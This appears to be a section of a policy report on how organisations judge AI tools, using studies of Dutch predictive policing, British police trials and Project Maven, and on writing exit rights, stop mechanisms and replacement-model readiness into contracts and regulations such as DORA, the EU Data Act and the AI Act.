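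AI can also change what a profession consists of. In 2021, Franz Strich, Anne-Sophie Mayer and Marina Fiedler studied a bank whose AI system had taken over lending decisions from its loan consultants. The consultants found ways to strengthen or protect their professional role after losing the decision at its centre. A system like this can make experienced staff feel demoted and give newer staff work that used to take years of training. Both groups then have reasons to praise or condemn the system that are unrelated to the quality of its decisions.

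### The people behind the Dutch crime predictions

In 2013 the Dutch police introduced the Crime Anticipation System, which predicts where and when crimes such as burglary are likely to happen. It divides the map into squares of 125 by 125 metres and the day into four-hour blocks, then calculates the chance of a crime in each square during each block from 50 variables, including past incidents and the distance to the nearest known burglar. Its developer doubted that patrol officers would want to interpret the results, so the police gave that job, and the title of intelligence officer, to staff who had until then gathered files for investigators. That earlier work had so little prestige that one of them called the department a shelter for officers with bad backs.

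*Hotspots and Blind Spots*, an ethnographic study of one large Dutch city, describes what happened next, based on 410 hours of observation and 18 interviews. The predictions were hard to use. Some maps marked whole districts as hotspots, and some predicted car break-ins where cars weren't allowed, so the intelligence officers had to choose which predictions to use. Choosing between two familiar burglary hotspots and two new ones, one officer consulted a colleague and picked the new ones because they thought patrols would get bored with the same streets. The officers also added possible suspects from other databases and put everything on a single slide for the briefing.

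At one briefing, several officers objected that a man on the slide was much too serious a criminal to be watched for causing a nuisance. An intelligence officer had found him in the police databases and added him by hand. The commander ended the discussion by saying the information came from the intelligence department, so there would surely be a reasonable link. Over two years, the intelligence officers became the main source for the patrols' weekly task lists, which neighbourhood officers had previously written.

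Patrol officers gave much of the credit to the algorithm. One was so impressed by the number of variables that he called the machine a monster. Another thought that neighbourhood officers had their own agendas and that the data might show something quite different. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*, a later study covering 31 months of the same fieldwork, describes the intelligence officers as knowledge brokers who translated predictions for people who could not examine them.

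If a supervisor had asked these patrol officers whether the system helped them, many would have said yes and meant it. But they had only seen the predictions with the intelligence officers' work added. The police could have separated the effect of the predictions from that of the added work by having the same intelligence officers prepare some briefings with the predictions and some with only a plain map of recent crimes. If patrols had done equally well with both, the force could have dropped the software and kept the intelligence officers. The ethnographers didn't measure whether the predictions were accurate, so the predictions may have been useful too.

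The intelligence officers also had reason to favor the system, because it had gotten them out of a back office. One said that patrol officers mostly didn't know what they needed, so she told them what to do.

### How the builders judged their own systems

*Understanding Data Professionals in the Police* (Fest, Schäfer and colleagues, Utrecht University, 2023) draws on interviews with 21 people who build or work with data systems for the Dutch police. The interviewees cared about privacy and fairness, and many had joined the police to do some good. The researchers asked them how they decided a system was good enough to try out or put into use.

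Most who discussed the question said user satisfaction was the most important factor. They also tested accuracy and security, but 12 conceded that there was usually no agreed standard for a good result. One said a dashboard had to turn green before his system could go live. When the interviewer asked who had decided what counted as green, he admitted that "data scientists just kinda make up" such things.

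The interviewees also had several ways of placing responsibility elsewhere. About half felt far removed from citizens, often because they didn't handle data on individuals. One said that nobody gets shot because he put something at the top of a list, then added that in a way this does happen, because the ranking determines what detectives see. Most pointed out that managers, colleagues or the final user also had a say and could catch mistakes. Twelve felt less responsible while a system was officially an experiment, and some put off questions of fairness until the system was closer to finished. Fest and colleagues attribute this distancing to a new job in which nobody has laid down who is responsible for what, and don't accuse the interviewees of bad faith.

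The two Dutch studies together suggest that users and experts can each treat the other's approval as evidence that a tool works. A patrol officer told the ethnographers that he trusted the people who understood the predictions to have thought about them. Some of the people he probably had in mind judged their systems by whether users like him were satisfied. The studies covered different years and mostly different systems, so this may not have happened with any single tool, but it is easy to see how it could. A supervisor can check for it by asking each group what it has tested itself and what it assumes someone else has tested.

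### British officers who weren't convinced

Professionals don't always come to believe in a tool. For *The 'uberization of policing'?*, Sandhu and Fussey (2020) interviewed 40 members of four British police forces that were developing or trying out crime prediction. A chief inspector and the software developers were enthusiastic. They imagined officers following directions on a phone from one hotspot to the next, as Uber drivers do, and planned to award points to those who complied.

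Many officers who had used such tools were sceptical, for good reasons. Some said they already knew what the software predicted, such as that shops get robbed in shopping centres. Others explained that police records show what the police chose to record, so predictions based on stop-and-search data would keep pointing to young black men. One noticed that patrols sent to a hotspot produce more records there, which strengthens the next prediction for that place. Researchers who study these systems make the same criticisms. One of the best-known British trials, in Kent, ended when the force decided not to renew its licence for the PredPol software.

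But the sceptics had interests too. One specialist in domestic violence felt disrespected by the idea that a machine could replace his expertise. An officer who says "we knew that already" may also be judging with hindsight, since a prediction often looks obvious once you've read it. The force could have asked officers to list the ten streets where they most expected crime before showing them the software's ten, then counted the crimes on the streets in each list.

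Some officers said they would switch the software on but rarely follow it, to satisfy managers who were tracking its use. These officers would appear in usage logs as regular users, so measuring dependence from the logs could overstate it.

It isn't clear why the Dutch officers came to trust their system while the British ones didn't. One difference is that the Dutch patrols got a tidy slide from a colleague who could explain it, while many of the British interviewees worked with police data themselves and knew how it was produced. The British study also relies mostly on what officers said they did or would do, and nobody followed them on patrol.

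### The soldiers who unplugged Maven

The first users of Project Maven also thought little of it. In late 2017 its team sent software to Somalia that marked objects in drone footage. The special operations forces there found it useless and disconnected it, according to Kraus. The journalist Katrina Manson explained why in an interview with Hendrix (*Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, 2026). The software examined each video frame separately, so its markings flickered as it recognised an object in one frame and missed it in the next. It also marked everything, which distracted the analysts watching the screens.

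The Maven team then sent someone who understood the analysts' work to join them. He helped them adjust the software, including whether it should mark a person with a box around them or a blob on top of them. A blob could hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. During a live raid, the software spotted someone hiding in bushes whom no human had seen, and opinions began to change.

The soldiers who resisted the software had accurately described particular faults, and they went back to using it once it suited their work better. If the Maven team had assumed they were afraid of change and ordered them to keep the software running, the team might have learned much less.

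The man in the bushes is harder to weigh. Finding him was a real success and could have saved lives, but more than half of Maven's detections were still wrong at that stage. Suppose the software makes 40 detections in a week, of which 18 are real people, and the analysts had already seen 17 of them. It has then found one extra person and raised 22 false alarms. That may well be worth it during a raid but not on a quiet night. The soldiers will remember the one discovery far better than the 22 false alarms, so someone has to count both, as well as the people the analysts saw and the software missed.

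### Four arguments for Maven

Maven's leaders believed strongly in the project, and some of their arguments deserve a serious answer. Drew Cukor, who ran it, had seen American forces in Afghanistan struggle to track roadside bombs with spreadsheets and slides. Manson writes in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* that Cukor wanted to stop the mistakes that led US forces to kill civilians, allies and their own troops.

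**It saves lives.** Better detection can prevent a mistaken strike, but total civilian deaths depend on the number of strikes as well as the average number of civilians each one kills. An official told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the US could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that language models had raised it to 5,000. If commanders used the first increase in full, the average killed per strike would have to fall by more than 90% for total deaths to fall. They might not use it in full, and a faster campaign might end a war sooner. Good evidence would therefore be a count of civilian deaths across whole campaigns, made by someone other than the targeting staff.

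Cukor was concerned for American troops, but the prospect of American deaths is part of what makes leaders hesitate before a war, as Pollard points out in *Guns Don’t Kill People…And Neither Do Robots (Yet)*, a review of Manson's book. If leaders believe AI has reduced that risk, they may go to war more readily. A tool could then protect soldiers in every battle and still lead to more deaths, and nobody on the targeting staff would be in a position to notice.

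**Delay kills people.** In August 2021 a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul. Maven had no part in it, but a member of the Maven team later wrote that the ten would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the project. An Air Force investigation gives this claim some support. It found that the video showed a child at the site about two minutes before the launch, and a good detector might have marked the child. But the investigation also blamed confirmation bias, so the crew would have had to believe the software over their own conviction that they were watching a bomber. The Pentagon could have tested the claim by running the software of that time on the Kabul footage, mixed with footage of justified strikes and of ordinary streets.

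An operator who uses this argument loosely can defend any tool, by blaming deaths that occur without it on delay and treating deaths that occur with it as a reason to improve it faster. To be fair, a supervisor has to ask whether the tool would have changed the outcome in the first case and whether it did in the second.

**The machine can't be worse than a human.** A senior member of the Maven team who had witnessed a friendly-fire attack in 2011 told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken that shot. He may be right, but he was judging from a case in which he already knew the humans were wrong. Machines also make mistakes that people wouldn't. Manson told Hendrix about a device that US forces used to call in a strike in Afghanistan in 2001. When the device came back on after its battery ran out, it had replaced the enemy's coordinates with its own, so the missile hit the Americans.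 Supporting the claim would require giving people and software the same material, including long stretches in which nothing happens, and counting false alarms as well as misses.

The usual justification is that a person checks the machine's work, but one officer described going through Maven's suggestions with "Accept. Accept. Accept." If operators accept nearly everything, a high acceptance rate is weak evidence of accuracy. A supervisor could test the operators' checking during an exercise by slipping in some suggestions known to be wrong and counting how many they reject.

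**The adversary will do it anyway.** General Chris Donahue, who had led Maven's early support for Ukraine, told Manson that adversaries would make the choice for America. A rival's progress is a good reason to want AI that works, but it isn't evidence that a particular tool does. A tool worse than the enemy's may be worse than none if it sends troops to the wrong place. Anyone who hears this argument can test it by substituting the name of a competing product. If it sounds equally convincing, it supports the goal but not the choice of one tool over another.

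Cukor also argued that the military had to use AI in real wars before it was reliable, because nothing else would improve it or teach soldiers to trust it. The software did improve in Somalia, which partly supports his argument. But by this reasoning, every failure is a reason to continue. The argument becomes fair if the team says beforehand how much improvement it expects and by when. For example, if half of all detections are wrong today, the team might promise to reduce that to a fifth of detections within six months, and agree to withdraw the software from operations if it can't.

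Cukor himself could still doubt the technology. When he met Manson again after leaving the military, he spoke of its "dark parts" and wondered whether America was its best custodian.

### The sceptic who took charge

Kraus mentions a sharp critic of Maven who in 2022 became head of the agency that had absorbed much of the project. Within a few years he was fully convinced of Maven's value. Supporters could reasonably treat his change of mind as strong evidence, because he had started out against the project and could see classified results in his new post.

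He had also become responsible for Maven. Under Staw's theory, that is a reason for suspicion, but a weak one, because he had inherited the project, and in Dhanda and colleagues' experiment the people who inherited a choice judged it least generously. His position could still have influenced him in other ways, for example because the staff who briefed him believed in the project. Maven was also changing. From early 2022 it helped US forces pass targets to Ukraine, as many as 70 on some days, and by then it was a different product from the one soldiers had unplugged in Somalia. These explanations could all be true. If he had written down in 2022 what he doubted and what would persuade him, others could now check whether the evidence met those conditions or he had changed them.

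### How much an opinion should count

Before testing a tool, a supervisor can roughly estimate how strongly an operator's statement supports it. This depends on how much more likely operators would be to make the statement if the tool were good than if it weren't. Suppose 90% of operators would say "we can't lose this" about a good tool, and 60% would say it about a mediocre one they were used to. The ratio is 1.5, so a supervisor who thought the tool had an even chance of being good should raise that estimate to 1.5 / (1.5 + 1), or 60%. Suppose instead that a known sceptic starts to support the tool, and that half of all sceptics would do so if it were good but only 10% if it weren't. The ratio is then 5, and a supervisor who started from even chances should raise the estimate to 5 / (5 + 1), or about 83%.

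These percentages are guesses, but they show why unanimous support can be weak evidence. If ten operators had reached their views separately, the supervisor could multiply their ten ratios of 1.5 to get about 58. In practice the ten share an office, have seen the same demonstration and repeat the same two success stories, so their combined support may be hardly stronger evidence than one operator's.

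The same calculation should apply to complaints. The Pentagon staff who resisted losing Claude may have been attached to it, but they may also have been right that a replacement gave inconsistent answers. Operators are often the only people who can notice such things. A complaint deserves more weight if the person can name a fault that others can look for, such as flickering markings, and say what would fix it. A general complaint that the new tool "just isn't as good" may still be correct, but someone has to find out the reason for it.

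### A fair test

Analysts in an intelligence cell might insist that their current model catches attack warnings that a proposed replacement would miss. Their supervisor could settle much of the question in a week or two.

The analysts should help choose the material, because they know which reports are difficult and an outsider might easily test the wrong thing. They might pick 100 old reports, each containing one warning that later events confirmed, and add 100 without any warning to reveal false alarms. Someone then spends the same time adapting the prompts to each model, so that the current one doesn't have an unfair advantage.

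Before anyone sees a result, each analyst writes down what they expect, for example that the present model will catch at least ten more warnings than the replacement. The supervisor also asks those who want to keep the model what result would make them give it up, and those who want to replace it what result would make them keep it. Some may say that nothing would change their minds, and it is worth asking them why. An analyst who answers "nothing, since we'd never finish the brief by six without it" is describing dependence. The supervisor needs to know about that, but it doesn't show that the model is accurate.

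The summaries go to the judges in random order, in the same layout and without the models' names. Experienced users may still recognise their model by its style, so the judges should also guess which model wrote each summary. If they are right much more often than half the time, the test wasn't really blind. Having them mark only whether the warning is there leaves less room for taste than asking which summary they prefer.

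Suppose the present model catches 88 warnings and the replacement catches 84. Both caught the same 80 and missed the same 8. Of the other 12, the present model caught 8 and the replacement caught 4. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur almost four times in ten. The analyst who predicted a lead of ten was too optimistic, though the present model may be slightly better, and a larger test could show whether it is. The supervisor would also compare the models' false alarms before deciding.

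The judges should have no stake in the outcome, which rules out the tool's buyers and builders, rival suppliers, and colleagues whose expertise the tool threatens. Analysts from another unit who do similar work are usually the best choice because they have no earlier recommendation to defend. They may not be tougher, though. The engineering firm's employees carried on with a predecessor's failing project nearly as often as with their own.

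Tests like this can't cover everything operators notice in daily work, so the cell can also keep a simple log. Analysts record each time they overrule the model and why, and a month later someone checks who was right. If the analysts were right in 30 of 40 cases, their complaints deserve a hearing even if no formal test has confirmed them. The log covers only disagreements with the model, so the supervisor should also have someone check a random sample of the summaries that everyone accepted.

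## Writing the right and the means to leave into contracts and rules

Even if a fair test shows that another model would do the job as well, the organisation still needs the right to leave its current supplier and the means to do it. Both are easiest to get before signing, while the supplier still wants the sale. Before anyone starts using a tool, the organisation should therefore work out how it would leave, because the exit plan shows which terms to ask for.

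### What an exit plan contains

Suppose an insurer wants an AI tool that reads claims and drafts decisions. Its exit plan might contain these entries:

| Part of the plan | What it settles | The insurer's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers | Which events make the insurer consider leaving | Accuracy below target for two months, a takeover of the supplier, a government order |
| Owner | Who decides, and who stands in | Head of claims, with the head of IT as deputy |
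| Inventory | What has to move | 40 workflows and 12 data connections |
| Return of material | What comes back, and in what form | Claim files with links and notes, prompts, and logs, all in formats other programs can open |
| Continued service | How long the supplier keeps working after the contract ends | 16 weeks at the current price |
| Deletion | When the supplier destroys its copies | 30 days after the insurer confirms that the returned files work |
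| Cost | What leaving requires | 2,400 hours of staff time, plus any fees |
| Time to leave | How long the move takes, according to the latest test | 22 weeks |

A buyer can easily ask for its data and forget the logs. If a customer challenges a decision two years after the tool is gone, only the logs will show what the model received and what it produced. The vendor must keep its copies until someone has opened the returned files in another program, because a readable file can still lack the analysis, as the New York police said of the file they got from Palantir.

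The entries also have to fit together. If the supplier can end the contract with eight weeks' notice and the move takes 22, the insurer needs at least 14 weeks of continued service after the notice period. It has asked for 16, which leaves a margin of two.

### Planned and stressed exits

In a planned exit, the customer leaves for reasons of price, performance or strategy, and the supplier is still running. In a stressed exit, the supplier has failed or a government has barred it, perhaps overnight. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Outsourcing and third party risk management* asks British banks and insurers to plan for each separately, and concentrates on stressed exits. (The authority is the part of the Bank of England that supervises these firms.)

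Most of the terms in the insurer's plan depend on a working supplier. A bankrupt company may be unable to run its service for another 16 weeks, even if it promised to. A company under a government order may have to cut customers off, as Anthropic had to in June with two of its models.

The authority suggests temporary measures such as escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of the software and releases it if the supplier fails. Escrow is less useful for a large language model, because the customer would also need the computers and staff to run it. A copy also doesn't help if the government has forbidden the customer to use the product, as it did with the Pentagon's contractors and Claude.

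The insurer therefore has to hold whatever it would need in a stressed exit before the exit begins. It can do part of this cheaply by copying its prompts, logs and claim files every week to storage the supplier doesn't control. It also needs a second, much shorter deadline. British regulators ask firms to set an impact tolerance, which is the most disruption to an important service they can accept. If urgent claims can wait three days, the insurer needs a way to handle them by the third day, even though the full move takes 22 weeks.

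### What banks and insurers must do

Finance has the most detailed rules on leaving a supplier. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and many other financial companies. It covers computing services in general, which would normally include a language model that a bank uses over the internet.

The bank must be able to end the contract for any such service if the supplier seriously breaches it, shows weaknesses in managing risk, or changes in a way that could affect the service. The contract must also provide for the bank to get its data back in an easily accessible format when the contract ends or the supplier becomes insolvent. These provisions don't mention prompts or agents, so a careful buyer names both in the contract.

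DORA requires more if the service supports a critical or important function, such as processing payments. The bank must then be able to leave without disrupting its business, falling short of regulatory requirements or harming its service to clients. It has to write exit plans, test them sufficiently, review them periodically and identify alternatives. The contract must oblige the supplier to keep providing the service for an adequate transition period while the bank moves to another supplier or brings it in-house.

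*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (European Commission, 2024) also requires an exit plan for each of these contracts, with a realistic schedule that fits the contract's termination terms. A bank considering a supplier outside the EU must also assess whether sanctions or embargoes could interrupt the service. Since the June order against Anthropic, a European bank has good reason to take this risk seriously when the supplier is American.

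British supervisors prescribe less. The Prudential Regulation Authority lets each firm choose how it would leave a provider. Its statement on outsourcing, which it expected firms to comply with by 31 March 2022, says they should have a continuity plan and an exit strategy for every material outsourcing contract. Firms should start on both before signing, decide who can activate them, and define success in measurable terms, such as cost and time. They need to test stressed exits only "as far as possible", so a firm that can't safely rehearse the whole move may test much less.

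A revised *Outsourcing and third party risk management* (2026) takes effect on 18 March 2027. Like the current version, it gives off-the-shelf machine-learning models as an example of purchases that may not count as outsourcing. A bank that downloads an open-weight model and runs it itself may therefore not have to meet the detailed expectations about exit, though it must still apply controls suited to the model's importance. This is reasonable with respect to supplier risk, because no supplier can switch such a model off, but the bank could still find a serious fault in the model and have to stop using it within a day.

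From the same date, UK regulators will require firms to report new or significantly changed material arrangements with suppliers and keep a register of them, according to A&O Shearman's *UK regulators final policy on operational incident and third-party reporting*. The registers should help supervisors see when many firms rely on the same AI company.

### What cloud suppliers must allow

DORA and the British rules make the customer responsible for getting suitable terms, while the EU Data Act obliges suppliers of cloud and similar services to let customers leave. Its switching rules have applied since 12 September 2025, according to A-Team Insight's *EU Data Act + DORA*. DLA Piper (2025) reads them as covering most software that customers use over the internet, with narrow exceptions for largely custom-built services and limited trials. On that reading, the rules would cover most hosted AI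 tools.

A customer must be able to start leaving with no more than two months' notice. The supplier must then keep the service running and give reasonable help during a transition period of up to 30 days, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Switching between data processing services*. CMS's *Data Act and Cloud Service Providers (Part 2)* explains that the customer can move to another supplier, take its data onto its own computers or have the data erased. In exceptional cases the supplier can take up to seven months for the transition. The customer can also extend the transition once, for as long as it thinks necessary.

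The Act bans switching fees from 12 January 2027. But suppliers may still charge a proportionate penalty for ending a contract early, as Deloitte Legal points out, so a customer that leaves partway through a three-year contract may face a large bill.

These rights also cover less of an AI tool than a buyer might expect. Customers can take their inputs to a service and its outputs, but not material the supplier protects as intellectual property or a trade secret. Prompts written by the insurer's staff should be exportable. It is less clear whether the insurer could take a model the supplier had adjusted using the insurer's claims, so the contract should settle this.

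The Act also doesn't require a workflow to run as well on the new supplier's software as it did on the old, so someone has to rebuild and check each one. The office whose 90 workflows would take 5,400 hours would need 12 people working full time for the three months of notice and transition. If it can spare only three people, the work would take a year, and the office should extend the transition period accordingly.

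### The stop button in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI tools more than the contracts for them. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems, including many used in hiring or to assess creditworthiness, to allow effective human oversight. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the wording as it stood at the end of July.

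None of this applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act and postponed duties that would otherwise have started in August. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Loyens & Loeff's *Digital omnibus on AI agreement* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in other products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the final text moved the deadlines to 2027 and 2028.

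Article 14 will let a loan officer reject the system's recommendation on a single application, which the officer then has to assess by hand. If the bank halts the whole system, its staff have to assess every application by hand, and the Act doesn't require the bank to be able to do that. The Act says makers may use backup plans to make a system more robust, but these are optional and concern faults in the system. Employers will have to assign oversight to people with suitable competence, training and authority. That might preserve some professional skill, but someone competent to check the system's assessments may still be far too slow to replace it.

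### American memoranda and voluntary standards

On 3 April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued two memoranda governing how US federal agencies use and buy AI. The memorandum on use, M-25-21, gave agencies a year to put minimum safeguards in place for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The safeguards include testing, monitoring, operator training and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm. An agency that doesn't meet these requirements must stop using the AI for that purpose, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

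The procurement memorandum, M-25-22, covers contracts that agencies put out to tender from autumn 2025. It directs agencies to guard against lock-in with terms on moving data and models, passing on knowledge and making prices clear. An executive order of July 2025 requires language models bought by the government to meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The order goes further than the memorandum on cost, because a supplier that fails to fix a breach must pay for decommissioning the model if the agency ends the contract.

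Neither memorandum covers national security systems, so neither required the Pentagon to plan how it would stop using Claude on its classified networks. The AI Act also excludes military uses.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework recommends that organisations have procedures for phasing out AI systems safely, and contingency processes in case a high-risk system from another company fails. It also recommends giving people clear responsibility, and working mechanisms, for disengaging or deactivating a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use. This is good advice, and it covers stopping the use of a system as well as replacing it. But the framework is voluntary, and each organisation decides how quickly it must be able to stop and how well it must work afterwards.

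### Whether exit plans work

Many European banks would find it hard to leave their suppliers. The European Central Bank's *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025) reported that 82% of the critical functions that large banks had outsourced to external companies were difficult or impossible to move to another supplier. Of these hard-to-move functions, 95% would also be difficult or impossible for banks to take back. By these figures, banks could neither easily move nor easily take back about 78% of their outsourced critical functions (0.82 × 0.95).

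Those figures come from the banks' own registers at the end of 2023, before DORA applied, and "difficult" covers a wide range of situations. Finextra's *ECB warns banks on outsourcing risks* reports an earlier analysis in which banks could not replace the supplier at all for about 5% of critical contracts and could not bring the work back in-house for about 20%. In most cases, then, leaving is hard but possible, and those are the cases where a good plan should help most.

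DORA has not yet solved the problem. Anneli Tuominen, a member of the ECB's Supervisory Board, wrote that more than a year after it began to apply, some banks were still behind in renegotiating contracts and planning for continuity (Tuominen, 2026, *Upgrading banks’ capacity to deal with digital risks*). The consultancy Thomas Murray (2026), which sells advice on such matters, lists outdated or untested recovery plans among the findings of BaFin, the German financial supervisor. Its list agrees with what Tuominen reported.

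According to KPMG, inspectors in Spain, Germany, Belgium and Greece have examined exit strategies and increasingly ask whether a bank's arrangements work in practice as well as on paper. A June conference, summarised in Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026), also recommended frequent drills that include senior managers.

In 2019 the Prudential Regulation Authority reviewed how insurers would cope if a company that administered their policies failed. The good plans it found named the people responsible, estimated cost and time, and rested on tested assumptions. Some insurers had also noticed that step-in rights, which let a customer take over a failing supplier's service, are hard to use when the supplier serves several insurers with the same staff and computers. An AI company that serves millions of customers from shared computers presents the same problem on a much larger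 scale.

Testing an exit can itself cause problems. According to Tuominen, changes to IT systems were the root cause of 38% of the major incidents that banks reported in 2025, and leaving a supplier is a large change. The insurer can start with a safer test by exporting last month's closed claims, rebuilding four of its 40 workflows elsewhere and timing the work. If the four take 240 hours, its estimate of 2,400 hours for all 40 is plausible, provided the four include some of the hardest.

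None of these findings shows that companies with tested plans leave faster or lose less than companies without them. Researchers would have to compare the two groups after suppliers had failed to find out. For now, the case for testing rests on the faults that tests reveal, such as a missing key or an alternative supplier that can't take another customer.

### Changing supplier and working without AI

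Nearly all these rules protect an organisation's ability to change suppliers. DORA mentions taking a service back in-house, but a bank could do that by running another language model on its own computers. The Commission's regulation requires financial companies to keep the skills to oversee their suppliers, which are different from the skills needed to do the suppliers' work. A bank could therefore have an excellent exit plan and two interchangeable AI suppliers, but no staff who could assess loan applications fast enough without AI.

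Regulators could fix part of this by requiring exit plans to also state the share of the work that staff could do by hand in the latest test. They needn't demand 100%. A bank that reported 15% and explained which applications it would handle first would be better prepared than one that had never checked.

A right to leave is also of little use if no alternative has been approved. Until the Pentagon cleared other models for its classified networks, it could have stopped using Claude there but could not have replaced it. The time needed to leave therefore has to include the time needed to approve the next tool. If the insurer's security team needs 40 weeks to approve a rival, leaving would take 40 to 62 weeks instead of 22, depending on how much rebuilding can begin before approval.

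Individual exit plans also don't show whether every customer could leave a supplier at once. The ECB found that 30 companies receive half of what large banks spend on critical external services. If 50 banks name the same backup supplier in their exit plans, each plan may look sound, but that supplier may be able to take on only five of them in the week that the first supplier fails. DORA gives European authorities direct oversight of critical suppliers, and they had designated 19 by November 2025, according to Banco de España's *Supervision of critical ICT third-party providers*. Those authorities are better placed than any single bank to ask about spare capacity.

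### Cost and small organisations

Exit plans cost money every year and may never be used. Dubach (2026) argues in *How DORA Made Sovereignty a Bank Problem* that spreading work across suppliers can also raise costs and produce worse technology, and that European alternatives have limited capacity.

A full exit plan may cost a small firm more than it saves. Suppose an accounting firm with 12 staff would spend 100 hours a year writing, reviewing and testing one, at €50 an hour, for a total of €5,000. If the firm has a 5% chance each year of suddenly losing its tool, and the plan would then save it €30,000, the plan is worth 0.05 × €30,000 = €1,500 a year, which is less than it costs. The firm could instead spend ten hours a year, or €500, on copying its prompts and files every month and keeping one page on who would do what. If this saved even half of the €30,000, it would be worth €750 a year,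 which is more than it costs.

Regulators accept much of this argument. DORA lets companies take their size and the importance of a service into account, and the British expectations on exit plans don't apply to credit unions. But the argument is weaker when the harm falls on someone else. If a small clinic loses its tool, having an exit plan may save it little money but make its patients much safer.

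Small organisations also can't bargain. An accounting firm that asks a large AI company for 16 weeks of continued service will probably be offered only the standard terms. British banks and insurers are expected to tell the Prudential Regulation Authority when a supplier won't include required terms, according to PwC, but this doesn't oblige the supplier to add them. The Data Act suits small customers better because they get its switching rights without having to negotiate.

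The switching rules make no exception for small suppliers, as Pinsent Masons notes, so they must grant those rights too. The European Commission has proposed exemptions for small and medium-sized suppliers and for custom-made services. Taylor Wessing explains that these would cover contracts signed before 12 September 2025, which could be costly to renegotiate, and would keep the ban on switching fees. The proposal was still pending in July 2026. If it becomes law, those suppliers will save money, but customers with older contracts will have to negotiate for exit terms that the law now gives them.

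## Keeping a replacement model ready

A contract can give an insurer the right to leave its AI supplier, but the insurer also needs another model that it has already tried on its own work. Few software developers seem to prepare one in time. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes in which developers moved away from models that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had retired. An estimated 82% of these moves came after the old model's shutdown date, when developers could usually no longer compare the new model with the old one or go back to it. Companies may do better, since these were open-source projects and many were probably not in daily use, although popular projects were as late as obscure ones.

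### An interface layer

An interface layer is software between an organisation's workflows and the models they use. Each workflow sends its request to the layer, which converts it to the format the chosen model requires and returns the answer. To change models, the organisation changes a setting in the layer instead of editing every workflow.

Only about 3% of the moves in Kim's sample involved software that already had such a layer. In 94% of all moves, developers had to edit the program itself because they had written the model's name into it. Developers with a layer added a median of 20 lines of code and those without one added 8, so the figures don't clearly support Kim's conclusion that a layer makes the job smaller. The difference may be because software with a layer was more complicated to begin with. Even with a layer, developers made 70% of their moves after the shutdown.

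A layer between an application and its models takes fairly little code to build. Developers who built one during a migration added a median of 164 lines in total. Someone then has to maintain the layer as suppliers change their interfaces, and if it breaks, the application can't reach any of the models behind it.

The layer gets an answer from the new model, but someone still has to check whether the answer is good. The layer can also hide failed requests. In one project that Kim found, a feature for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time after its model was no longer available. A layer should therefore alert a person whenever a request fails or the layer switches models.

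### Prompts under version control

Version control keeps every past version of a file, with a note of who changed it and why. Programmers use it for code, and an office can use it for prompts and agent instructions, along with the exact model and settings they were written for. Each change takes about a minute to record, and the notes preserve the reason for each sentence in a prompt, but they can't show whether the prompt will work on another model.

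Research on how well a prompt tuned for one model works on another gives mixed results. *PromptBridge* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's o3 solved 92.27% of a set of programming problems with a prompt tuned for GPT-4o, and 98.37% with one tuned for o3. That gap measures what an office would gain by rewriting the prompt, not whether the old prompt did any harm. Two other papers compared borrowed prompts with the new model's ordinary performance. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that a prompt tuned for one model lowered another's accuracy by 1.4% on average. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), borrowed prompts helped in 31 of 49 pairings and hurt in 16.

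Companies that have moved real products to new models report fairly small losses. Tursio, which makes a search tool for business databases, had to switch models twice in quick succession. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tursio's old prompts passed 97.3% of the company's tests on GPT-4.5-preview and 98% on GPT-4.1, where rewritten prompts passed them all. Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a system that answers 5.3 million customer-service questions a month. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) reports that the old prompt carried over "surprisingly well" and that neither manual nor automatic rewriting clearly improved on it.

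Rewriting prompts for a new model can take a lot of time. Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues (2026) report in *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* that adapting product-catalogue prompts by hand at Amazon took about 60 person-days per model, while an automated method needed two days of supervision. On Nova Lite, the experts' text prompt raised the F1 score, which combines precision and completeness, from 75.05% to 76.61%. On the stronger Nova Premier, their text prompt did no better than the old one. An office should therefore test its old prompts on the new model before rewriting them.

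Small losses can still add up. *AI Assurance* (2026) describes business systems that pass a question through five prompts, from a safety check to the final formatting. If each prompt works 98% of the time and their failures are unrelated, all five work only about 90% of the time (0.98⁵), so someone has to check every prompt.

Many of the problems in switching models come from the output format. Venkataraman and colleagues found that the description of the task carried over reliably, while instructions about output format and a supplier's conventions needed work. Verint rejected two OpenAI models because they couldn't consistently produce the format its software required, but fixed the same problem in another model by adding examples to the prompt. Keeping the format instructions in a separate file makes it easier to change them without changing the task description.

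### Moving agents

An agent depends on its harness, the instructions, tools and software that let a model carry out a series of steps. Harnesses carry over to a new model less predictably than prompts. In *VERSE* (2026), ten harnesses tuned for one model gave almost no benefit on average with a different model. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), a harness tuned with GPT-5.4 improved results in all five other set-ups, though two of these used the same model with different reasoning settings. Both results fit an explanation suggested in *VERSE*: fixes for mistakes that many models make, such as badly formed commands, carry over, while fixes for one model's quirks don't.

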